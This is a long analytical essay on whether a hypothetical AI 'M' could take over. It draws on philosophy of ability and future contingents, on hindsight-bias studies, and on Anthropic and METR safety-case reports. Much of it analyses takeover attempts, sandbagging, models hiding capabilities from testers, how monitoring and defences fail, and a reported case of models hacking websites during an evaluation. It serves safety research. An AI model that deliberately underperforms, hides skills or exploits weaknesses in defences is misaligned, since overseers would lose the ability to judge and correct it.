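|---|---|---|
| Alice | One always hits the bullseye, and others are less reliable | True |
| Billy | Some are certain to miss, and the rest might hit | Indeterminate |
| Carol | All of them miss the board | False |

This revises the act conditional analysis, which Boylan had developed with Mandelkern and Schultheis. One suitable action is still enough for ability, but the action now has to settle that the agent succeeds.

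The result depends on time because the first step keeps only the worlds that match ours up to now. Once the unreliable player has hit the top half, those worlds no longer include any where the dart landed in the bottom half. In all the remaining worlds, the player made the same attempt and hit the top half. So one of the available actions, the one the player actually took, led to the top half in every remaining world, and "the player was able to hit the top half" is now true, even though the player's skill hasn't changed. In a footnote, Boylan adds that we can coherently call someone a terrible darts player while admitting that they were able to make a particular shot.

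"Can't" implies "won't" for a simpler reason. If every available action is certain to fail and the agent has to take one of them, the agent will fail.

The theory applies to M even if M's computer is deterministic, because Boylan uses "possible" in an everyday sense. That sense holds fixed only some relevant facts, such as that the coin has two sides and lands heads about half the time.

In May, M is like Billy. If it does nothing, there will be no takeover that month, and if it tries, it might succeed or fail. So "M can take over in May" is indeterminate. Unfortunately, the verdict would be the same for January, when M's chance of success is 0.02, and for September, when it is 0.92.

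Boylan has a partial answer to this. "I can pick you up from work" seems true even though the speaker's car could break down on the way. On Boylan's account, we normally hold fixed that the car will keep running, so we don't consider a breakdown. In September, someone could similarly ignore M's 0.08 chance of failure and truly say that M can take over. But the theory doesn't specify how small a chance must be before we may ignore it, so we still have to choose a threshold.

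### Is a prediction already true?

Boylan's theory draws on a much older dispute about predictions. Aristotle asked whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. The battle seems inevitable if the prediction is already true, and impossible if it is already false. But battles depend on what people decide, so Aristotle concluded, on the usual reading, that the prediction is neither true nor false yet. He still thought it necessary that there either will or won't be a battle.

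"There was a sea battle yesterday" is true or false even if we don't know which, so the point isn't just that nobody knows.

Philosophers call statements about events that may or may not happen future contingents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* describes several theories of them, which give these verdicts the day before:

| Theory | "There will be a battle" | "There will not be a battle" | "There will or there won't" |
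|---|---|---|---|
| Three values (Jan Łukasiewicz) | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Supervaluations (Richmond Thomason) | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | True |
| All such predictions are false (C. S. Peirce, as Arthur Prior read him) | False | False | False |
| One actual future (William of Ockham) | True or false, but we can't tell which | The opposite | True |

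Each of these views except Łukasiewicz's resembles a view about whether M would have succeeded in an attempt it never made. Thomason's verdicts are like Stalnaker's, Peirce's are like Lewis's, and Ockham's are like those of people who believe in primitive facts.

Łukasiewicz's theory has trouble with the word "or". Suppose a battle and an eclipse are both indeterminate. If the value of an "or" sentence depends only on the values of its parts, then "There will be a battle or there won't be a battle" must have the same value as "There will be a battle or there won't be an eclipse", even though only the first is certain.

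Thomason's theory avoids this by defining truth in terms of whole possible futures. A prediction is true if it is true in every possible future and false if it is false in every one. A battle happens in some futures and not in others, so the prediction that there will be a battle is neither true nor false. But every future either contains a battle or doesn't, so the "or" sentence is true.

Those who think all such predictions are false take "there will be a battle" to mean that the battle is inevitable. On this view, it is false that there will be a battle and also false that there won't, which is hard to believe. Boylan has another reason not to base a theory of ability on this view. It would imply that people can never avoid doing what they in fact do. If M takes over, that alone doesn't show that M couldn't have refrained.

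Thomason's theory has difficulty with hindsight. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob has bet on a horse called Frisco. Halfway through the race, Rob tells him that Frisco will win. Frisco does win, and Bob says that Rob was right. On Thomason's theory, Rob's prediction was neither true nor false when he made it, because Frisco could still have lost. Ockham's theory handles the example better, since Rob's prediction matches what actually happened. But its critics doubt that other futures were ever really possible if one future was already marked as the actual one.

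### Truth that depends on when we ask

In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, MacFarlane tries to do justice to how a prediction looks both before and after the event. Jake predicts a sea battle while it is still open whether there will be one the next day. The next day, during the battle, Sally tells him that his prediction turned out to be true. MacFarlane thinks that the prediction was neither true nor false as assessed on the first day, and that Sally is also right.

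The theory makes truth depend on two times, the time when someone makes a claim and the time when someone assesses it. To assess Jake's prediction, we consider only the possible histories that pass through both:

| When we assess the prediction | Histories we consider | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| When Jake makes it | Some with a battle, some without | Neither true nor false |
| The next day, during a battle | Only those with a battle | True |
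| The next day, with the sea at peace | Only those without a battle | False |

The philosopher Gareth Evans had objected to theories of this kind. He argued that we judge an assertion correct or incorrect once and for all, like any other act, and that if its correctness could change over time, it would be unclear what the speaker was aiming at. MacFarlane answers with a version of rock-paper-scissors for several players. Playing "rock" can beat one opponent and lose to another, so nobody can aim simply to win, but the game still makes sense.

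On MacFarlane's account, someone who asserts something must defend it when challenged, and withdraw it if the defence fails. If someone proved to Jake on the first day that the battle was still unsettled, he would have to withdraw his prediction. The next day, the same proof wouldn't matter, because Jake could point to the ships.

Whether this works is disputed. *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation* (Besson and Hattiangadi, 2019) argues that the theory refutes itself even if we grant all of MacFarlane's assumptions, and MacFarlane later set out to correct shortcomings in the original paper. But the theory describes how people talk before and after an event, and claims about ability seem to follow the same pattern.

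Suppose an engineer says in May that M could take over that month, and M does. Assessed in June, her claim is true, because the attempt and its outcome are now part of history. People in June needn't have discovered some feature of M that everyone missed in May. M's weights, its access and the defences gave it a 0.36 chance of success, and that is still the right description of its position in May.

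It also doesn't follow that the engineer had good grounds for what she said. If a colleague had challenged her in May, she could have defended the claim that M had a 0.36 chance of succeeding, but not the claim that an attempt would work. Similarly, someone who correctly guesses that a coin will land heads gives us no reason to trust their guess about the next toss.

A claim about M can become true in this way only if M makes an attempt. As time passes, events rule out more and more possible histories. If M does nothing in May, then by June we have ruled out every history in which it made an attempt that month, including those in which it succeeded. We then have no outcome to compare with the engineer's claim. We may never be able to check her claim, whereas we can check Jake's prediction within a day whatever happens.

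### Four histories of M

Consider four ways the year could go. In all of them, M would have the same 0.36 chance of success if it tried in May. By October, Boylan's theory gives these verdicts:

| What happens | "M was able to take over in May" |
|---|---|
| M tries in May and succeeds | True |
| M tries in May and fails | False or indeterminate, depending on M's options |
| M never tries | Indeterminate |
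| M tries for the first time in September | Indeterminate |

If M tries to take over in May and succeeds, a developer who had reported that M could not do so was wrong. One who had reported a 0.36 chance would not have to withdraw that estimate, because it implies that 36 in every 100 such attempts would succeed. The takeover doesn't show that success was likely, or that M would succeed again in the same circumstances.

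If M tries in May and fails, whether it was able to take over depends on how we list its options. Suppose it could only make an attempt or do nothing. The attempt failed, and doing nothing wouldn't have led to a takeover in May either, so it is false that M was able to take over. Austin would object, as he did about his putt, that M could have done it in exactly those conditions. Now suppose that each route was a separate option and M took the closed one. It could have taken the open route instead, with a 0.72 chance of success. Since that attempt might have succeeded or failed, it is indeterminate whether M was able to take over.

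The failure also doesn't show that success was improbable. In September, M has a 92% chance of success, and if it failed, it would still have had that chance beforehand. In May, 64 of every 100 attempts would fail, and in 50 of those 64, M would have picked the closed route. So if all we know is that M failed, there is a 78% chance that it guessed wrong. Investigators might see that M was stopped by the closed route and conclude that it had never been dangerous, even though picking the open route would have raised its chance of success from 36% to 72%.

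If M never tries to take over, the claim is as indeterminate in October as it was in May. M's inaction over the summer doesn't show that it was unable to take over, because an AI that was able but unwilling would have behaved the same way.

Boylan's theory can lead to a different answer if M's training makes an attempt impossible. Boylan holds that Lehrer's man can't take a red candy, because his circumstances rule it out and so every action open to him leaves the candy in the bowl. Similarly, if we hold fixed that training rules out any attempt by M, the theory implies that M can't take over. This reading of "can" is wrong for the takeover claim, because it counts an unwilling AI as unable.

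Suppose M first tries in September and succeeds. Its success doesn't show that it could have succeeded in May, because by September M knew which route was open, and in May it would have had to guess. The records might show which route was open in May, and perhaps which one M would have favoured, and this could justify an estimate higher or lower than 0.36. But it would still be an estimate of M's chances in an attempt it never made.

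The claim that M "could already have succeeded in May" also has a reading on which it is true but barely informative, because an agent can have an ability at one time and use it at another. Once M has taken over in September, Boylan's theory implies that M was able in May to take over *in September*, because whatever it did in May turned out to be part of a history that led there. By the same reasoning, M was also able to take over in September when it was January, and even on the day its developer first switched it on. How informative the claim is therefore depends on when the success would have happened.

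### Hindsight bias

A takeover would show that M had been able to take over, but not how likely it had been to succeed. People tend to confuse the two. Psychologists have published hundreds of papers on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning of it.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first, students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words. One version described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, while the British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. The students then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

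One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, Fischhoff added a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Three of these reports were false, since the British won. The table gives the average estimates from one run, with 20 students in each group:

| Outcome | Estimate by students who got no report | Estimate by students who read that this outcome happened |
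|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such comparisons using four events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The reports raised the estimates for all 24 outcomes they described, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Only about 2% of the students who read a report treated its outcome as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

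The reports also changed which facts students thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who got no report rated the relevance of this fact at an average of 4.28 on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.78 among those who read that the British had won and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

These results alone don't prove that anyone made a mistake, as Fischhoff recognised. We can learn from an outcome about the situation that produced it. Someone who knew of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas had won, could properly raise their estimate after hearing of another Gurkha victory. There is also no agreed way to check a probability for a unique event. If someone claims that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%, nobody can prove them wrong, because the absence of a war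 rules out only an estimate of 100%.

Fischhoff's second experiment avoids this difficulty. He asked 80 students who had read a report to answer as they *would* have answered without it. Anything they had learned from the outcome was therefore irrelevant, but for 13 of the 16 reported outcomes their estimates were still higher than those of students who hadn't read a report. The average difference was 9.2 points, nearly as large as before. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students who hadn't read a report had answered. Their guesses for an outcome were mostly higher if they had read a report of it themselves.

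In the second experiment, the results for the Gurkha war were much weaker. Students who read that the British had won put the probability of that outcome at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among students who got no report. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in a stalemate without a settlement, gave the reported outcome a slightly lower probability than students who got no report. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for this except sampling error.

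Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's findings have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) reported the success in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*. They repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. In a study of 608 people, they also replicated a related experiment from 1977, with an effect of 0.40 (FORRT, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*). But Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, took their own failed attempt as a sign that the original experiment does not replicate well. Many other kinds of study support hindsight bias, so it is probably real, but the size of the effect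 in Fischhoff's original task is uncertain.

Learning may cause part of hindsight bias by making it harder for people to recall what they used to think. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports a 2023 finding by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned the true values only for other items of the same kind. These people also became better at estimating new items.

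One attempt gives only limited evidence about the chance M had of succeeding. If the developer thinks it equally likely that M did or didn't know in May which route was open, its estimate of that chance is 0.54, the average of 0.72 if M knew and 0.36 if it didn't. A success makes it twice as likely that M knew as that it didn't, which raises the estimate to 0.60. A failure lowers it to 0.47. If the developer was already certain that M didn't know, the estimate should stay at 0.36 whatever happens. A success therefore doesn't justify concluding that M had been bound to succeed.

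After a takeover, investigators would probably trace M's steps backwards from the result. Fischhoff suggests that reasoning backwards can hide the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings. The investigators would see that the route M chose had worked, and could easily forget that the other route had looked just as good.

People can't rely on memory to correct for this. In another study, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. A developer should therefore write down its estimate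 of M's chances, and the reasons for it, before anyone knows how an attempt turns out. This matters most if the attempt fails, because staff who had put M's chance of success at 36% may otherwise remember thinking M was harmless.

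## Evidence about an attempt that cannot be tested

A developer may write down M's chance of success in advance to guard against hindsight bias. The developer cannot estimate that chance by letting M try a few hundred times and counting the successes, because a single success would be a catastrophe. Simulated attempts are safer, but they change facts that should be held fixed when estimating M's chance in the real world. The defenders are actors or programs, the systems are copies, and M may notice that the attempt is simulated.

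### Unknown facts and missing facts

The developer could discover some of what it doesn't know about M. One of the two routes is open in May, and an engineer could find out which by inspecting both. But there may be no fact about which route M *would* have picked in an attempt it never made.

| Question about M in May | Is there a fact? | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which route is open? | Yes | Inspecting both |
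| How often would defenders be too slow? | Yes, at least roughly | Surprise drills |
| How often does M carry out its own part correctly? | Yes, at least roughly | Tests on practice systems |
| Which route would M have picked? | Perhaps not | Nothing, if M's weights leave it open |
| Would the attempt have succeeded? | Disputed | Nothing, if it was a matter of chance |

Reporting that "we don't yet know whether M would have succeeded" suggests that more research would reveal the answer. Yet a developer who had learned everything there was to learn about M and the defences might still only be able to say that M had a 0.36 chance of success. Reporting uncertainty about M's *chance* of success is safer, because drills and tests can reduce that uncertainty.

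### How an inability argument works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants. For AI, the usual starting point has been an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one whose main claim is that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The sketch divides this claim into "capability red lines", which are particular dangerous skills, and offers evidence that the system hasn't crossed them. The paper presents the sketch only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sound.

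*Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard structure in more detail:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists strategies that the AI or its users could follow to cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that an AI that can't do the tasks can't carry out the strategies either.
3. The AI fails the proxy tasks, even after further training aimed at them.
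4. That training reliably brings out whatever skill the AI has.
5. The AI will go on being unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with the AI and its users.

Test results can directly support the third of these premises, but the conclusion depends on all six. If the AI is a better strategist than the red team, it might find a plan that involves none of the tested skills.

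The argument supposes that nobody is restricting the AI, so it holds far fewer facts fixed than a claim about M in May does. It is strong when it works, because a system that would fail even without defences would presumably fail against real ones. But it doesn't work for M, whose chance of success would be 0.9 with both routes open and the defenders asleep, so M's developer can only argue that the defences would stop it.

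*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) uses capability tests to estimate the probability of an unacceptable outcome *given* that an AI schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. This is close to the chance that an attempt would succeed. The paper also separates being unable to scheme from being unable to do harm. An AI might be unable to hide its plans but still be dangerous if nobody monitored it, or it might hide them well but be unable to do harm.

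### Anthropic's claims about its models

Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its models might act against people's intentions with serious consequences. They cover actions that raise the risk of a later catastrophe, which is less demanding than taking over. A model that couldn't do this could hardly take over, so a well-supported finding that it couldn't also supports the claim that it couldn't take over. Finding that a model *could* do it would not settle whether it could take over.

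Anthropic (2025) based part of its first such report, a pilot, on the claim that its models were weak at deception in complex tasks. One test behind this claim measured how well a model could sandbag (deliberately underperform) on research. Anthropic cautioned that it lacked high confidence in its "elicitation of these capabilities", meaning that the testers may not have brought out everything the models could do.

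In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine the tests of its alignment, and that it had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to complete long software projects. The claim Anthropic put first in August, about covert capabilities, also concerns limits on ability. Covert capabilities are, roughly, the abilities a model would need to get around the oversight people rely on to judge and correct it.

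The ratings have risen along with the models:

| Date of report | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

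Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report, gives the clearest reasons for the change. In February, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In April, it wrote "hours or days" when describing Mythos Preview. It also conceded that the new model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under consideration. Because limited access couldn't rule out those actions, an argument that such a model couldn't perform them has to rest on limits in its skills.

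A "low" rating reflects both how likely the model is to try and how likely it is to succeed if it does, so we can't infer the chance of success from the rating alone. Anthropic assesses the two separately before combining them. Suppose the combined probability is 0.001. The model might have a 0.01 chance of trying and a 0.1 chance of succeeding if it tries, or a 0.002 chance of trying and a 0.5 chance of succeeding. The risk is the same, but people are relying heavily on the model's motives only in the second case.

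### METR's reviews

In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, but the rest of Anthropic's case didn't persuade them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

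The review was "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Most of the reassurance therefore rests on limited capability, which is becoming harder to demonstrate. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It couldn't find one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its reasons included the trend across earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and the model's lapses,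 such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success.

Those lapses make it reasonable to doubt that Mythos 5 could carry out a long plan without help. But they show only that the model is unreliable, not that it can't do it, and they don't show how often it would succeed.

METR has also agreed with a conclusion despite finding the evidence offered for it weak. In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research and development as very low, relying partly on a survey of people who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests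 and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

By November the disagreement had shifted to where a threshold lay. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. We should expect this kind of disagreement as systems improve, because rough evidence is enough to show that a model is far below a threshold, but careful people can disagree about the same results when it is close.

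### From parts to the whole

Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and testers have measured how often a model completes each one. If the steps are independent and have the same chance *p* of going right, the chance that all ten do is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Near the bottom of the table, a small error in the estimated chance of completing each step causes a large error in the estimated chance that the whole attempt succeeds. A tester who puts each step at 0.90 will report that the attempt would probably fail, but if the true figure is 0.95, it would probably succeed. Errors matter much less near the top. A tester who measures 0.50 when the true figure is 0.60 underestimates the overall chance by a factor of six, but both the estimate and the true chance are below 1%.

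Tests of ordinary size are too small to tell high success rates apart. Suppose a model succeeds in 95 of 100 trials of a task that stands in for each of the ten steps. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. The chance of succeeding at all ten steps could then be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.80.

All this assumes that one step going well tells us nothing about the others. In a real attempt the same things would affect many steps, such as how well the model understands the company's network, or whether the defenders are distracted. The three columns on the right show how much the overall chance depends on the connection between failures:

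| Chance of each step | Failures never coincide | Steps independent | Steps succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The zero is correct because each step could fail on a different tenth of occasions, so that every attempt fails. Testers could therefore know that each step has a 0.90 chance of success and still not know whether the attempt would always fail or would work 90% of the time.

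A less extreme case is probably more realistic. Suppose the defences are poor half the time, when each step has a 99% chance of success, and good the other half, when each has an 81% chance. Each step then succeeds 90% of the time on average. Multiplying that average across ten steps gives a 35% chance of completing them all, but the actual chance is about 51%, and most of it comes from the times when the defences are poor.

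Retries have a similar effect. If the model can retry any step once, and a failed step does no harm, its chance of success at each step rises from 0.90 to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and its overall chance rises from 0.35 to 0.90. A test that scores one try at each task is therefore weak evidence about a model that can retry in secret. The single-try figure applies when a failure would alert the defenders.

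An inability argument can avoid much of this arithmetic if there is one step that the model almost never manages. With nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05, the overall chance is about 0.05, and improving the other nine can't raise it above that. The argument then depends on whether that step is necessary. If the model could also pay a person to do it, with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of getting past the step by either method would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, and the overall chance would be about 0.48.

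In August, Anthropic listed eight pathways to serious harm, including a model copying itself out of the company and a model poisoning its successors' training data, and claimed that the list was sufficient. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks such a list is useful, but that ruling out the dangers on it shows little about the others, especially when the developer has prepared for exactly the listed ones. This is a fair criticism of any argument that a model can't take over because it lacks the skills on a list.

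Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps an attacker must complete should do the same for the steps a defence relies on. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to attempt harm many times to succeed, that some attempts would occur where the company is monitoring, that staff would detect at least one of those, and that they would then limit the damage. If each of these four claims had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%.

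### A poor score shows inability only if the model tried

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because it didn't use it. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying is meant to distinguish these cases, but a model that convincingly imitated a weaker one could appear to be trying.

Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that M can or can't do some task that a takeover needs. If M can't, it always fails the test. If it can and it tries, it fails 5% of the time. If it holds back, it always fails. After one failure, the probability that M can do the task depends on how likely a capable M would be to hold back:

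| Chance that a capable M holds back | Probability that M has the skill, after one failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the developer learns nothing from the test. Repeating it doesn't help much either, because more tests reduce the error from bad luck but not the error from M holding back. If there is a 0.2 chance that a capable M would hold back every time, even a thousand failures only lower the probability that M is capable from 19% to about 17%.

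The usual remedy is to train the model further on the proxy tasks, for example with human demonstrations of how to do them. *Safety Cases* requires the model to fail even after this training. Suppose a capable M has a 50% chance of holding back, and the training prevents this four times in five. The probability that M has the skill would then be 13% after a failure with the training, compared with 34% after a failure without the training.

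The hard part is estimating the figure of four in five. One way is to have one team train a model to hide a skill it clearly has, then ask a second team to bring the skill back without knowing how it was hidden. If the second team succeeds with very little training, the remedy looks strong against that kind of hiding. It might still fail against a model that had learned by itself to hold back, in a way nobody designed. The remedy can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that passes after training may have learned the skill during that training. That would be a false alarm for a developer who only wants to know what M can do today, but it makes little difference to one who is worried about someone stealing the weights, since the thief could train M too.

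A model can underperform on a test without intending to. Mowshowitz doubts that deliberate sandbagging would go undetected for long, but thinks that models already underperform somewhat through lack of motivation, which is harder to catch. Evaluators can't tell from a test score whether a model is hiding its skill or just not making much effort, and either way the score understates what the model could do if it tried.

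A model that was good at deception could deliberately fail tests of deception, so low scores show that M is bad at deceiving people only if M isn't deceiving the testers. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also accepts that if its claim about covert capabilities were wrong, many of its other claims would fail too. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he is as suspicious of evidence from tests as people are of drug results in mice.

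The history of earlier models breaks the circle. A model that could barely follow instructions couldn't have been faking its scores, and if each new model is only slightly better than the last, a skill at faking should show up first as clumsy attempts that get caught. Anthropic reasons similarly that if any of its own models had been steadily pursuing dangerous goals, it would expect to have seen warning signs. This is the best reply available, but it depends on small steps between models. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was bigger than the ones before it, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight.

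The size of a step also isn't always obvious. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of capabilities, about a month's progress. On a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, which was lower than the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%. But on METR's software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. A developer who relies on small steps has to decide which of these measures is relevant.

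The argument also depends on people noticing the warning signs, which Mowshowitz doubts they would. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it reviewed its records after trouble at OpenAI.

The lack of incidents is better evidence about some abilities than others. METR counted the lack of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key research field as evidence that it couldn't. That is reasonable, because thousands of people are trying hard to get models to do their research. Very few are trying to get one to take over the world. If nobody asks a model to do something and it isn't inclined to do it unprompted, the lack of incidents is almost no evidence about whether it could.

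### What the evidence supports in late 2026

For weak systems, evidence can support the claim "This model could not take over if it tried." If a model completes each of ten necessary steps only half the time, even after training, then errors of a few points in the measured rates or a modest amount of holding back wouldn't change that conclusion. The claim is then as secure as most engineering claims about safety. It applies only to that model, with the tools and access the testers allowed for. Anthropic's August report, for example, assesses models that existed on 15 July 2026, and its conclusions don't extend to later ones.

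The claim that an AI couldn't take over if it tried is harder to defend for the strongest models. METR's best guess is that the risk is low, and there are good reasons to think the models of mid-2026 were too unreliable to carry out a takeover. But METR's tests couldn't put an upper limit on the abilities of one of those models, and nobody has measured the chance that it would succeed if it tried. The tests don't support the claim that it could take over either, because proxy tasks are designed to test abilities a dangerous model would need, and a model could pass all of them and still be unable to take over.

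A range is more honest. Suppose M's developer has run its tests and drills and is left with these estimates for May:

| What the attempt needs | Lowest plausible chance | Highest plausible chance |
|---|---|---|
| M carries out its own part correctly | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Defenders do not respond in time | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| M picks the open route | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All three, if independent | 0.21 | 0.86 |

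The last figure in the third row allows for the possibility that M has already found out which route is open and is hiding that knowledge. The resulting range is wide, but it may be enough to act on. If the developer should pause M whenever its chance of success is above 10%, the whole range is above that threshold and more testing would only cause delay. If the threshold is 50%, the range doesn't settle whether to pause M, and the table shows that it would be most useful to find out what M knows about the routes.

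## Whether loss of control can be dated to the first moment an AI could succeed

A developer who puts M's chance of success somewhere between 0.21 and 0.86 can often decide whether to pause it without settling whether M "could" take over. People who date the loss of control need a more definite answer. Their argument goes like this:

1. There is a first time at which the AI could take over if it tried.
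2. From then on, human survival depends on the AI's choices.
3. To depend on someone else's choices in this way is to have lost control.
4. Humanity therefore loses control at that time, even if the AI never makes an attempt.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* makes a similar argument. Carlsmith thinks people start relying on an AI's motives once it could take over, but he doesn't say that they have lost control at that point.

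The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the premises, which show only that people have lost control *by* that time. They might have lost it sooner. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay expects rising AI capability to push out meaningful human control before any AI has a decisive strategic advantage. The argument therefore has to assume that nothing else has already ended human control.

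### Whether there is a first time

M's chance of success rises from 0.02 in January to 0.92 in September, and nothing in between marks when M first "could" succeed.

A defender of the argument can reply that a blurred boundary may still mark a real change. Nobody can name the second at which night falls, but noon and midnight are clearly different. M's position in September is also very different from its position in January, so humanity may lose control at some point between the two. This is a good reply if the only objection is that the date is imprecise.

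Setting a threshold for "could" doesn't help when the chance of success falls as well as rises. If M is equally likely to pick either route, an attempt in May has a 43% chance of success at night and a 29% chance during the day, when the defenders respond faster. Suppose "could" requires a chance of at least 40%. M could then take over on any night in May but not on any day, so humanity would lose control every evening and regain it every morning. Nobody would describe the month that way, even though the danger is greater at night. The words "from then on" in the argument would also be false if the developer closed the open route in August.

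The date also depends on which facts we hold fixed, so the engineer and the security officer would give different dates. This problem is easier to solve, because the argument is about when people actually come to depend on M. We should therefore hold fixed the access M actually has and the defences actually in place.

Indeterminacy is harder to deal with. Unless we ignore September's small chance of failure, Lewis's account makes it false all year that M would succeed if it tried, and Boylan's makes it indeterminate all year whether M can take over, so neither gives us even an imprecise first time.

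We can avoid these problems by talking about M's chance of success given an attempt, which has at least a rough value in every month. But if that chance rises gradually, there is no first moment here either unless we pick a threshold, and the date on which people lost control would then depend on the threshold we chose.

### First try or last try

Some critics object to calling the first AI that could take over a "first try". Developers have already built many general AI systems that were too weak to take over, and have learned from each one. A system that ended human control would come after all of these, so the critics think "last try" would be a better name. Earlier AIs would probably do much of the work of building that system, so it might not be humanity's try at all.

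"First" counts only AIs that could succeed in taking over. Carlsmith accepts that people can learn from earlier failures, including takeover attempts that they catch. He adds that people sometimes get complex things right on the first try, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. But practice with weak AIs may not be similar enough, for the same reason that Bob's good conduct as mock dictator of a town proved little about how he would act as a real one.

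"Last" is also the wrong word unless the AI tries to take over and succeeds. If it doesn't try, people may go on to build a more powerful AI, and they will have to get that one right as well.

How much people can learn from earlier systems depends partly on how patient the AIs are. Suppose M will make exactly one attempt, with equal probability in January, March, May, July or September. Its average chance of success over those months is about 40%, so there is about a 60% chance that the attempt fails and people get a warning. If M waits until September, the chance of a warning is only 8%. The critics' optimism is therefore more reasonable for reckless AIs than for patient ones.

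### What depends on the AI's choices

In May, M has a 36% chance of taking over if it tries and no chance if it doesn't, so its choice makes a difference of 36 percentage points. The difference is 2 points in January and 92 in September. People depend on M's choices to some extent all year, and they depend on them more as its chance of success grows.

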